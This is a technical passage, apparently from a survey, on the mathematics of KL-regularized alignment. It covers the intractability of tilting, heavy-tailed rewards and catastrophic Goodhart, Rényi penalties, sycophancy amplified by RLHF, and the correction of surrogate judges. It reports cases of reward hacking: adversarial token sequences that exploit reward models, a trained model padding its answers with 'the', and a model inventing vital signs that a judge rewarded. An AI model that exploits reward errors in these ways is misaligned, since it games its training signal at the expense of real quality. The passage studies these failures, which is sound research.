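The sampler evaluates the original network at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. The proof that this is exact assumes the network's scores are exact everywhere, which is a strong assumption here. If the reference is a standard normal and the tilt moves its mean by five standard deviations, the shifted points are centred at least five standard deviations out, where a trained network has seen almost no data. The rarity that makes reweighting need many samples can therefore also make the network's scores inaccurate.

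In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra and colleagues extend the method to convex rewards that depend on only $k$ linear combinations of the output's coordinates. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so they combine many tangent planes into a function slightly above the reward. The tilt for this function is a mixture of linear tilts, which they can sample, and they then reject some of the samples to correct the difference. The number of planes is at most

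$$\left(1 + \frac{4LR}{\beta}\right)^k,$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the reward changes and $R$ is the radius of the region that the $k$ combinations can occupy. With $LR = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 1,681 for $k = 2$ and about $10^{16}$ for $k = 10$. The result also assumes exact scores and outputs of bounded size.

Tilting is much harder for rewards that curve downwards. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi prove that it can be intractable even for $r(x)/\beta = -c\,(w \cdot x)^2$, which depends on a single linear combination of the coordinates of $x$. Their proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether $d$ integers $w_1, \dots, w_d$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. The reference model sets each coordinate of $x$ to $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin flip, so $w \cdot x = 0$ exactly when $x$ describes an equal split. With $c = d + 5$, an equal split has weight 1 and every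 other $x$ has weight at most $e^{-(d+5)}$. There are only $2^d$ possible values of $x$, so the unequal splits have total weight below 0.005. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution produces one more than 99% of the time, so a fast sampler would solve the partition problem.

Conditioning on one linear combination of the pixels, measured with Gaussian noise, tilts the distribution by exactly this kind of reward. So this common Bayesian update can be intractable for a diffusion model, even when its scores are exact.

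The theorem assumes that randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time ($\mathrm{NP} \not\subseteq \mathrm{BPP}$). This implies P ≠ NP, and both are still open. The theorem does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, so it still stands now that the conjecture has been refuted. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Nobody can now use the conjecture to argue that the hard cases take exponential time. For downward-curving quadratics that depend on many combinations, Gupta and colleagues had already proved hardness in 2024 under a different assumption, that there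 exist one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on these functions.

Both hardness results concern the worst case. The partition problem is easy when the integers are small, so the proof for a single combination needs rewards that vary over an exponentially large range. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi acknowledge that the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients, though they think one is unlikely. A real image model with a moderate reward could be far easier.

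The difficulty also depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* compares it with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outputs must move to turn one distribution into another. With a Wasserstein penalty, the optimal solution moves each reference output to a nearby point with a higher reward. This is a standard convex optimization problem for downward-curving rewards, so the rewards that made tilting intractable become easy, while some upward-curving ones become hard. But switching to Wasserstein distance gives up the interpretation as conditioning, because the reference model might never have been able to produce the moved outputs.

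## When the target distribution exists and means what was intended

A target distribution must exist before it can be sampled or approximated. It does not exist if the partition function is infinite or the reference model cannot produce the wanted outputs, and it is not uniquely defined if the event has probability zero and more than one reasonable conditional distribution. Even a well-defined target can favour outputs that nobody wanted if the reward that defines it contains errors.

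### When the partition function is finite

Take a standard normal reference and the reward $r(x) = x^2$. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{x^2/\beta}$ gives a function proportional to $\exp\left(-x^2\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\beta\right)\right)$. For $\beta > 2$ this is again a normal density with mean 0, and

$$Z = \left(1 - \frac{2}{\beta}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(x) = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 2}.$$

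The variance is 3 at $\beta = 3$ and 21 at $\beta = 2.1$. At $\beta = 2$ the weighted density is flat, and below 2 it grows with $|x|$. Its integral is infinite in both cases, so no tilted distribution exists.

The objective then has no maximum either. A normal model with variance $s^2$ has expected reward $s^2$ and KL divergence $\tfrac12(s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$, so

$$J = \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)s^2 + \frac{\beta}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\log s^2,$$

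which grows without limit in $s^2$ whenever $\beta \le 2$. A training run would still produce some model, but its variance would depend on when the run stopped.

Whether $Z$ is finite depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference model. If rewards are normally distributed, $Z$ is finite at every $\beta$. If the probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, then $Z = \beta/(\beta - 1)$, which is finite only for $\beta > 1$. The $x^2$ example is of this kind, since large values become rare at roughly the rate $e^{-t/2}$. A developer who gradually lowers $\beta$ on such a reward can pass the point where the target distribution stops existing without any sign of it in the training code. If the reward is heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

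### Outputs the reference model can produce

An output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after tilting. Kang (2026) shows in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that for rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the ratio of tilted to reference probability lies between $e^{-2B/\beta}$ and $e^{2B/\beta}$.

The final layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability, so the raw network can produce any text. But many samplers discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. If $\pi_0$ includes that truncation, a text that needs a discarded token has zero probability at every $\beta$. Some targets give probability only to outcomes that are possible under $\pi_0$, yet no policy can produce them, because the model controls only part of what happens.

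The same bound limits how probable tilting can make an output that is possible but very unlikely. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, tilting can multiply a probability by at most $e^{20}$, or about $4.9 \times 10^8$, so an output that the reference model produces once in $10^{12}$ attempts will have a probability of at most 0.0005. To see it often, the developer has to lower $\beta$, widen the range of the reward, or start from a reference model that produces it more often.

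### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

A developer may want images that satisfy an exact equation, such as agreement with a measurement. If the model's outputs are continuous, the event that an image satisfies the equation usually has probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The usual remedy is to condition on a narrow band around the event and let the band shrink, but the resulting distribution depends on the band's shape.

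Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent exponential variables with mean 1, and condition on their being equal. We can require $|X - Y| < \epsilon$ and let $\epsilon \to 0$. This band has the same width everywhere, so the limiting density of $X$ is proportional to $e^{-x} \cdot e^{-x} = e^{-2x}$, which has mean 1/2. If we instead require $|X/Y - 1| < \epsilon$, the width of the band is proportional to $x$, so the limiting density is proportional to $x e^{-2x}$, which has mean 1. The conditional mean of $X$ is therefore twice as large in the second case, although $X - Y = 0$ and $X/Y = 1$ describe the same event.

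Letting $\beta$ go to zero has the same problem. The rewards $-(x-y)^2$ and $-(x/y - 1)^2$ are both maximized exactly where $x = y$, but as $\beta$ shrinks, the mean of $X$ under the tilted distribution approaches 1/2 for the first reward and 1 for the second. So two developers who agree about which outputs are perfect can end up with different distributions over them, because their rewards penalize near misses differently. This problem mostly doesn't arise for text, because the set of highest-reward texts has positive probability under an untruncated language model with a length limit. The tilted distribution then converges to the reference model conditioned on that set.

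Kang studies the case where a user ignores the tilt and takes the response that a learned reward ranks highest. If the best response to every prompt wins by a fixed margin, and some further conditions hold, the number of human comparisons needed to bring the expected loss below $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Earlier guarantees for recovering the whole tilted distribution require about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons. Picking the best response takes much less information than getting every probability right. However, a fixed margin is a strong assumption for long texts, where near-ties are common.

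### Heavy-tailed rewards and catastrophic Goodhart

The most discussed failure of the target comes from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the utility the developer cares about and $X$ is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty protects $V$ when training raises $r$.

It need not if $r$ is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, they prove that some distribution has an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. To build it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, scaling everything else down slightly. These outputs each have a reward above $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

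$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr(r > t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because $\log(1/\Pr(r>t))$ increases more slowly than $t$ for a heavy tail.

Suppose that $\Pr(r > t) = t^{-2}$ for $t \ge 1$, so the mean reward is 2. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases the mean to 22, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a billion to $10^{-8}$ instead gives the same mean, with a KL divergence of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ nats.

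With a light-tailed reward this is impossible. Since $J(\pi)$ never exceeds $\beta \log Z$, every model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta \log Z$$

for any $\beta$ at which $Z$ is finite. A bounded KL divergence therefore bounds the expected reward, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero.

They then extend the heavy-tailed result to language models. Appending a given token to a text has only one possible outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight each text by a factor that depends on its reward and compute the next-token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. The resulting model can have an arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. If $V$ is light-tailed, the light-tailed bound applies to it, and expected utility ends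 up no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize it. None of these results requires $V$ and $X$ to be independent.

Their next theorem is that when $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper bound, expected utility under the tilted distribution grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The last step of their proof assumes its conclusion, but a short argument fills the gap. The weight factorizes as $e^{r/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$, so under independence the tilt changes the distribution of $V$ exactly as if the error $X$ were absent. This argument requires $Z$ to be finite at every $\beta$, but their definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails, for which $Z$ is infinite below some positive $\beta$ and the limit is undefined.

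### Conditioning on a high reward

Perhaps the KL divergence is to blame for all this. To check, Kwa and colleagues drop the penalty and condition on $r \ge t$ for a rising threshold $t$, again with $V$ and $X$ independent. They assume that $X$ is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high level about twice as often as one draw does. They also assume that the tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by a factor of more than $t$. Then

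$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[V].$$

When a high threshold $t$ is exceeded, $X$ nearly always exceeds it with little contribution from $V$. The tail of $X$ is so flat there that a moderate change in $V$ hardly affects the probability of success, so conditioning leaves the distribution of $V$ almost unchanged. The proof then shows that the other possibilities, chiefly that $V$ reaches $t$ by itself or that both are moderately large, are too rare to matter.

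The opposite happens if $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero, as it does for normal errors. Each unit that $V$ contributes then makes the remaining requirement on $X$ far easier to meet, and the conditional expectation of $V$ grows without limit if $V$ is unbounded above. Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. If $V$ is standard normal and $\Pr(X > t) = e^{-t}$, conditioning weights the density of $V$ by $e^{v}$ for values of $v$ below the threshold, so average utility approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

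The Gibbs conditioning principle, which derives the tilt from a batch of samples with a high average, also fails when one extreme value can produce that average. Let $\Pr(r > t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, so the mean is 1.5, and suppose that 1,000 samples average at least 2.5. Their total must then exceed its expected value by at least 1,000. The probability that at least one sample is above 1,000 is about $10^{-6}$, while the probability that at least two are above 500 is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, some 30,000 times smaller. So a single sample almost certainly supplies the whole excess, and the others look like ordinary draws. Any given sample is the extreme one with probability 1/1,000, and this probability shrinks as the batch grows, so the distribution of one sample approaches the reference distribution instead of a tilt. As in the catastrophic Goodhart construction, a reward of about $n$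 appears with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is here the batch size.

### When errors depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, because what makes an output fool a reward model often also makes it bad. Kwa and colleagues show that a small departure from independence can be enough to lose the good result. Let the utility $V$ be standard normal, and let the error $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ is between $-1$ and 1, and exactly 0 otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of utility, yet a very high reward nearly always comes from a large error on a mediocre output. They give the limiting utility as 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of the interval need the smallest error to reach a given reward. Their point still holds, because utility stops growing in either case.

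Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two dependent cases. If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with mean zero, then at high thresholds

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r > t] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\, t.$$

They assume that $V$ has a larger variance than $X$, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption, utility can fall. If $V$ has variance 1, $X$ has variance 4, and their covariance is $-1.5$, the slope is $-0.25$. Exact tilting also lowers the mean of $V$, to $-0.5/\beta$, so a light-tailed reward with a finite $Z$ can make the model worse at every $\beta$.

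In their heavy-tailed case, $V$ is exponential with mean 1 and large errors occur mainly when $V$ is small. Raising the threshold now pushes expected utility below its average and toward zero, the lowest possible value. If the tail of the error falls as $1/t$, a threshold of 100 leaves an expected utility of about 0.01. If it falls as $1/t^2$, expected utility is about 0.0001. The lighter tail lowers expected utility more because a large error is then stronger evidence of low utility.

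### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Generated text is closer to what a KL-regularized model would write, so they conclude that the reward is probably light-tailed. This suggests that the error is light-tailed too, although heavy tails in $V$ and $X$ could in principle cancel.

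Sixteen thousand samples can reveal nothing about events much rarer than one in 16,000. So they also ran an adversarial search, which changed tokens over 1,000 iterations to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of $-1339.70$ under Llama. Consider a model that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is

$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.70) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

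The paper calculates the gain in expected reward as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329)$ and prints the result as 0.02571, but the product is 0.0190. The printed figure would be right if the average score were $-0.3329$. Either way the gain is tiny, whereas the same 13.35 nats would be enough to condition on the best one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs. With the smaller gain, the mixture beats plain Llama in the KL-regularized objective only if $\beta$ is below about 0.0014.

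They had to create heavy tails artificially to observe the catastrophe. In best-of-$n$ simulations with up to 65,536 draws, utility kept rising when the error was normal. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 draws. They also trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The reward passed $10^9$, and the model filled its answers with "the".

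Kwa and colleagues note that models with almost no KL divergence are only one family among many with very high rewards. They think training is more likely to raise reward and divergence together, perhaps improving utility as well. They expect more trouble when a developer caps the divergence. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid enormous losses. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they attribute the overoptimization that others have measured to dependence between error and utility. On this evidence, dependence is a more urgent problem than heavy tails for present reward models.

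### Rare rewards in text of limited length

A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded, $Z$ is finite at every $\beta$, and no reward is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

A single output is enough to show the practical problem. Suppose that one text has probability $10^{-9}$ under the reference model and reward $r$, and every other text has reward 0. Its share of the tilted distribution is

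$$\frac{10^{-9} e^{r/\beta}}{1 - 10^{-9} + 10^{-9} e^{r/\beta}}.$$

The text's share of the target distribution is 6% at $r/\beta = 18$ and 99% at $r/\beta = 25$. With $\beta = 0.1$, these values correspond to rewards of 1.8 and 2.5. The share exceeds half once $r/\beta$ passes $\log 10^9 \approx 20.7$, even though a million samples from the reference model would probably not include the text.

### Rényi penalties

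One response is to change the penalty. KL divergence averages the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so multiplying a tiny probability by a huge factor costs little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, which averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm:

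$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. A KL budget of 1 nat lets the model write a text with probability $10^{-9}$ up to 5.9% of the time. The same budget in Rényi divergence of order 2 allows only 0.004%.

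If the developer maximizes expected reward under a Rényi cap that is too tight for the model to write only the highest-reward outputs, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \max\big(r(y) - t,\, 0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the cap fixes the threshold $t$. At order 2, the weight grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. This optimum exists if the reward has a finite second moment, so it covers some power laws for which no KL tilt exists. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at $t$ with limiting extreme rewards, but the truncation removes outputs with low rewards. The slower growth of the weight is what restrains the high ones. The truncation has a cost of its own, because every output with a reward below $t$ becomes impossible.

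They also prove a bound for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $\exp(-(t/K)^\theta)$ for some scale $K$, where $\theta = 2$ is the Gaussian rate and $\theta < 1$ allows heavy tails. The gain in expected reward is at most a constant times $(D_\alpha + C)^{1/\theta}$, plus another constant, so a fixed Rényi budget keeps reward inflation bounded. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the bound grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. These bounds do not cover power-law tails, and they limit only the measured reward, not true quality.

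Their experiments do measure quality, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model and evaluated it on 128 held-out prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved further from the reference, while with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared, without any artificial change to the reward, when a model learned to write token sequences that exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

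The main experiment kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the divergence from the effect of a stronger penalty. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, and a higher order strengthens the penalty at the same $\beta$. Some of the stability may therefore come from weaker optimization, which KL with a larger $\beta$ could also have achieved.

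### How tilting amplifies sycophancy

A reward can mislead without any extreme values. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, and it often increases after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this to a property of the tilt. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Since $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, subtracting the reference average gives

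$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}.$$

Tilting therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. For large $\beta$, the right-hand side is close to $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)/\beta$, so whether agreement increases depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

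At smaller $\beta$, rare high-reward answers can reverse the direction in which tilting changes sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreeing answers always have reward 1, while correcting answers usually have reward 0 and occasionally a much higher one. If 1% of correcting answers have reward 2 and the reference model agrees half the time, the tilted model agrees 72% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 40% at $\beta = 0.2$, and only 0.5% at $\beta = 0.1$. Agreement falls below the reference model's 50% at $\beta \approx 0.22$. A developer who measures sycophancy at one penalty therefore can't assume that it will change in the same direction at another.

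The gap in average reward comes from human comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards, so the gap is the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one. It can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability 0.7 in 90% of comparisons and with probability 0.0001 in the other 10%, agreement wins 63% of the time, but the gap is $-0.16$.

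To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They instructed the model to agree with the user in 64 answers and to be accurate in the other 64. Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than accurate ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, so part of the gap could reflect the reward models' preference for an encouraging style.

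They derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. Write $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, and subtract

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of every agreeing answer. Of all models that agree no more often than the reference, the new optimum is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original tilted distribution. In the example at $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.94 and agreement returns to 50%. The correction leaves whatever sycophancy the reference model already had. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which training may learn to fool, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

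### Choosing which outputs to label

Developers can also repair the reward before optimizing it, if they know where to look for its errors. Suppose a cheap automatic judge gives scores $j$, the true reward $h$ requires an expert, and the budget covers a limited number of expert labels. Labeling typical outputs of the reference model $\pi_0$ fails when the judge overrates outputs that are rare under $\pi_0$, because the labels miss them and the tilt then makes them common.

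Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the damage. Let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label, and let $r$ be the corrected reward. Compared with optimizing $h$ directly, optimizing $r$ loses at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\, C(\rho)\, \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

in the KL-regularized objective. Here $C(\rho)$ is the largest factor by which any plausible tilted distribution exceeds $\rho$ at any output. They call a tilt plausible if its reward is close enough to the judge's, and the bound needs both $h$ and $r$ to be in that class.

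$C(\rho)$ is smallest when $\rho$ is the envelope, which gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any plausible tilt gives it. When the plausible rewards differ from the judge's by a limited variance and a limited range $S$, the envelope is the judge-optimized distribution with the probabilities of its rarer outputs multiplied by up to $e^{S/\beta}$ before normalization. The developer can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from the judge-optimized model and rejecting some of them. If every output is much rarer than $e^{-S/\beta}$, as with long texts and a modest $S$, all outputs are multiplied by nearly the same factor, so the envelope barely differs from the judge-optimized model.

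Suppose that $K$ bad outputs have a total reference probability of $\epsilon$, the judge overrates all of them, and labelling an output corrects the judge only on that output. Fixing the judge takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels with samples from the reference, but $K \log K$ with samples from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other distribution can improve on that order.

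They tested the method on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored their completeness. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. In one encounter, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and a pulse of 72, and the judge gave it full marks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the reference ratings in place of physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight rated notes. The table gives the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

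| Notes used to correct the judge | Reference quality (0–1) | Three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Drawn from the reference model | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Drawn from the envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The size of the difference in invented vital signs is much less certain, with an interval from about 5 to 41 percentage points. One run produced 26 of the 38 bad notes that make up the 19.8%.

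A second experiment computed the tilt exactly, which removed the uncertainty about training. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. Tilting the model at $\beta = 0.25$ towards a judge that rewards agreement raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on reference samples, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on envelope samples it fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference model. Because each question had only two possible answers, a label could directly replace the judge's score for an answer. A judge of open-ended text has to generalize from its labels to outputs that no expert has seen.

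## What the control can change and what it cannot

A target distribution can exist and express exactly what the developer wants, yet be unreachable because the model writes only part of the history. When an agent books travel, for example, conditioning reweights both the agent's queries and the replies from the airline's website, but the agent writes only the queries.

### Choices and luck

Let $a$ stand for what the model writes at some step, $o$ for the response it gets, and $P(o \mid \text{past}, a)$ for the probability of that response. Tilting the whole history by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives one h-transform for the model and another for its environment:

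$$\pi^*(a \mid \text{past}) = \pi_0(a \mid \text{past})\,\frac{h(\text{past}, a)}{h(\text{past})}, \qquad P^*(o \mid \text{past}, a) = P(o \mid \text{past}, a)\,\frac{h(\text{past}, a, o)}{h(\text{past}, a)}.$$

A developer can train the network to follow the rule for $a$, but nobody can make the airline's website follow the rule for $o$.

The problem doesn't arise for a model that only writes text, because the "response" to a token is the same text with that token added, which has probability 1 before and after tilting. The reward must also be a fixed function of the text. If a developer exponentiates the scores of noisy raters and then averages the results, a text whose scores have variance $s^2$ gets a bonus of about $s^2/(2\beta)$ because raters disagree about it.

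Suppose instead that an agent chooses once between two actions, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The safe action pays 1. The risky one pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.3 on average. At $\beta = 0.5$ the average weights are

$$h(\text{safe}) = e^2 \approx 7.39, \qquad h(\text{risky}) = 0.1\,e^6 + 0.9 \approx 41.24.$$

Conditioning the whole history therefore gives the risky action a probability of $41.24/48.63 \approx 0.85$. The gamble pays off in 98% of the histories that include this action, because the lucky outcome contributes 40.34 of the 41.24.

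The agent can copy the conditioned process's choice of action, but it cannot change the probabilities of the outcomes that follow. With those probabilities fixed, the best policy under the KL-regularized objective weights each action by the exponential of its average reward divided by 0.5. The weights are $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$ for safe and $e^{0.3/0.5} \approx 1.82$ for risky, so the policy chooses the safe action 80% of the time.

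| Policy | Chooses risky | Chance of a payoff it assumes | Actual average reward | Actual objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| From conditioning the whole history | 85% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| KL-regularized, chances fixed | 20% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.76 |

An agent that took its policy from the conditioned history would do worse than it did before alignment. The conditioned policy favors the gamble at any $\beta$ below about 1.07. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it always gambles, while the policy with fixed chances always plays safe.

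### Levine's account and remedy

Levine describes the same optimism in terms of value functions. In a random environment, an action's value under exact inference is a soft maximum over what might happen next, so one very good outcome can outweigh many likely bad ones. Levine explains that the calculation works as if the agent could change the environment, subject to a KL penalty. In the example, raising the chance of a payoff from 10% to 98% gives a KL divergence of 2.15 nats, which is a penalty of 1.07 units of reward at $\beta = 0.5$. This imagined change raises the gamble's average payoff from 0.3 to 2.93, which more than offsets the penalty.

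The remedy is to forbid the purchase. Levine considers only distributions over histories in which the environment keeps its true probabilities. The environment's terms then cancel in the log-ratio, and the KL penalty covers only the model's own choices. Levine's derivation uses a uniform prior over actions and no separate $\beta$. With a reference model and a final reward it becomes

$$V(\text{past}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{Q(\text{past}, a)/\beta}\right], \qquad Q(\text{past}, a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\left[V(\text{past}, a, o)\right],$$

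where $V$ at the end of a history is its reward. The policy chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid \text{past})\,e^{(Q - V)/\beta}$. Conditioning would replace the plain average in $Q$ with $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}[e^{V/\beta}]$, which is never smaller.

For an agent in a random environment, KL-regularized alignment is still variational inference, but it only approximates conditioning because the agent cannot produce the exact posterior. The optimum is the distribution closest to the posterior, in KL divergence, among those the agent can produce. In the example, it is 1.66 nats away, and training cannot reduce this gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents has the same target, since the sampled runs contain the environment's real responses.

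Researchers have also trained agents by literal conditioning. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs to predict the next action given the total reward that followed, and at deployment the user asks for a high total. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a gambling example in which these methods fail even with infinite data. The agent has three actions, and the best one always pays 1 while the others pay random amounts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this failure to choosing actions whose rewards have a high upper tail instead of a high average.

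*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a success criterion that does not match the objective. In the earlier example, the two match if a run with reward $r$ counts as a success with probability $r/3$. The safe action then succeeds a third of the time and the risky one a tenth of the time, so conditioning on success chooses the safe action 77% of the time. The paper finds that conditioning with a matching criterion improves the policy but can change it too little when actions have little influence on success. For example, if two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, conditioning on success picks the better one only 55% of the time.

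Many agents get a pass-or-fail reward, which matches the objective in this sense, but conditioning can still go wrong when there is a second decision. Suppose action A leads to a choice that the reference model gets right one time in ten, and action B leads to a fair coin flip. If the reference model picks A and B equally often, it passes 30% of the time. Conditioning on passing picks B five times in six, because a pass was five times as common after B as after A. The resulting policy passes 58% of the time. With the coin's odds held fixed and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-regularized policy usually picks A, then makes the right choice almost every time, and passes 97% of the time. Conditioning on the whole history does not distinguish the model's own rare good choice from a lucky coin flip, although the model can repeat only the choice.

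### Uncertainty that the agent can resolve

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes control as inference on different grounds. In its example, the agent does not know which environment it is in but can find out by acting. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or $-2$ every time, with equal prior probability, and the remaining actions give slightly less than 1. An agent that will play many rounds should try the action with the unknown reward once. At worst it loses 3 compared with taking the first action, and at best it gains 1 in every round from then on.

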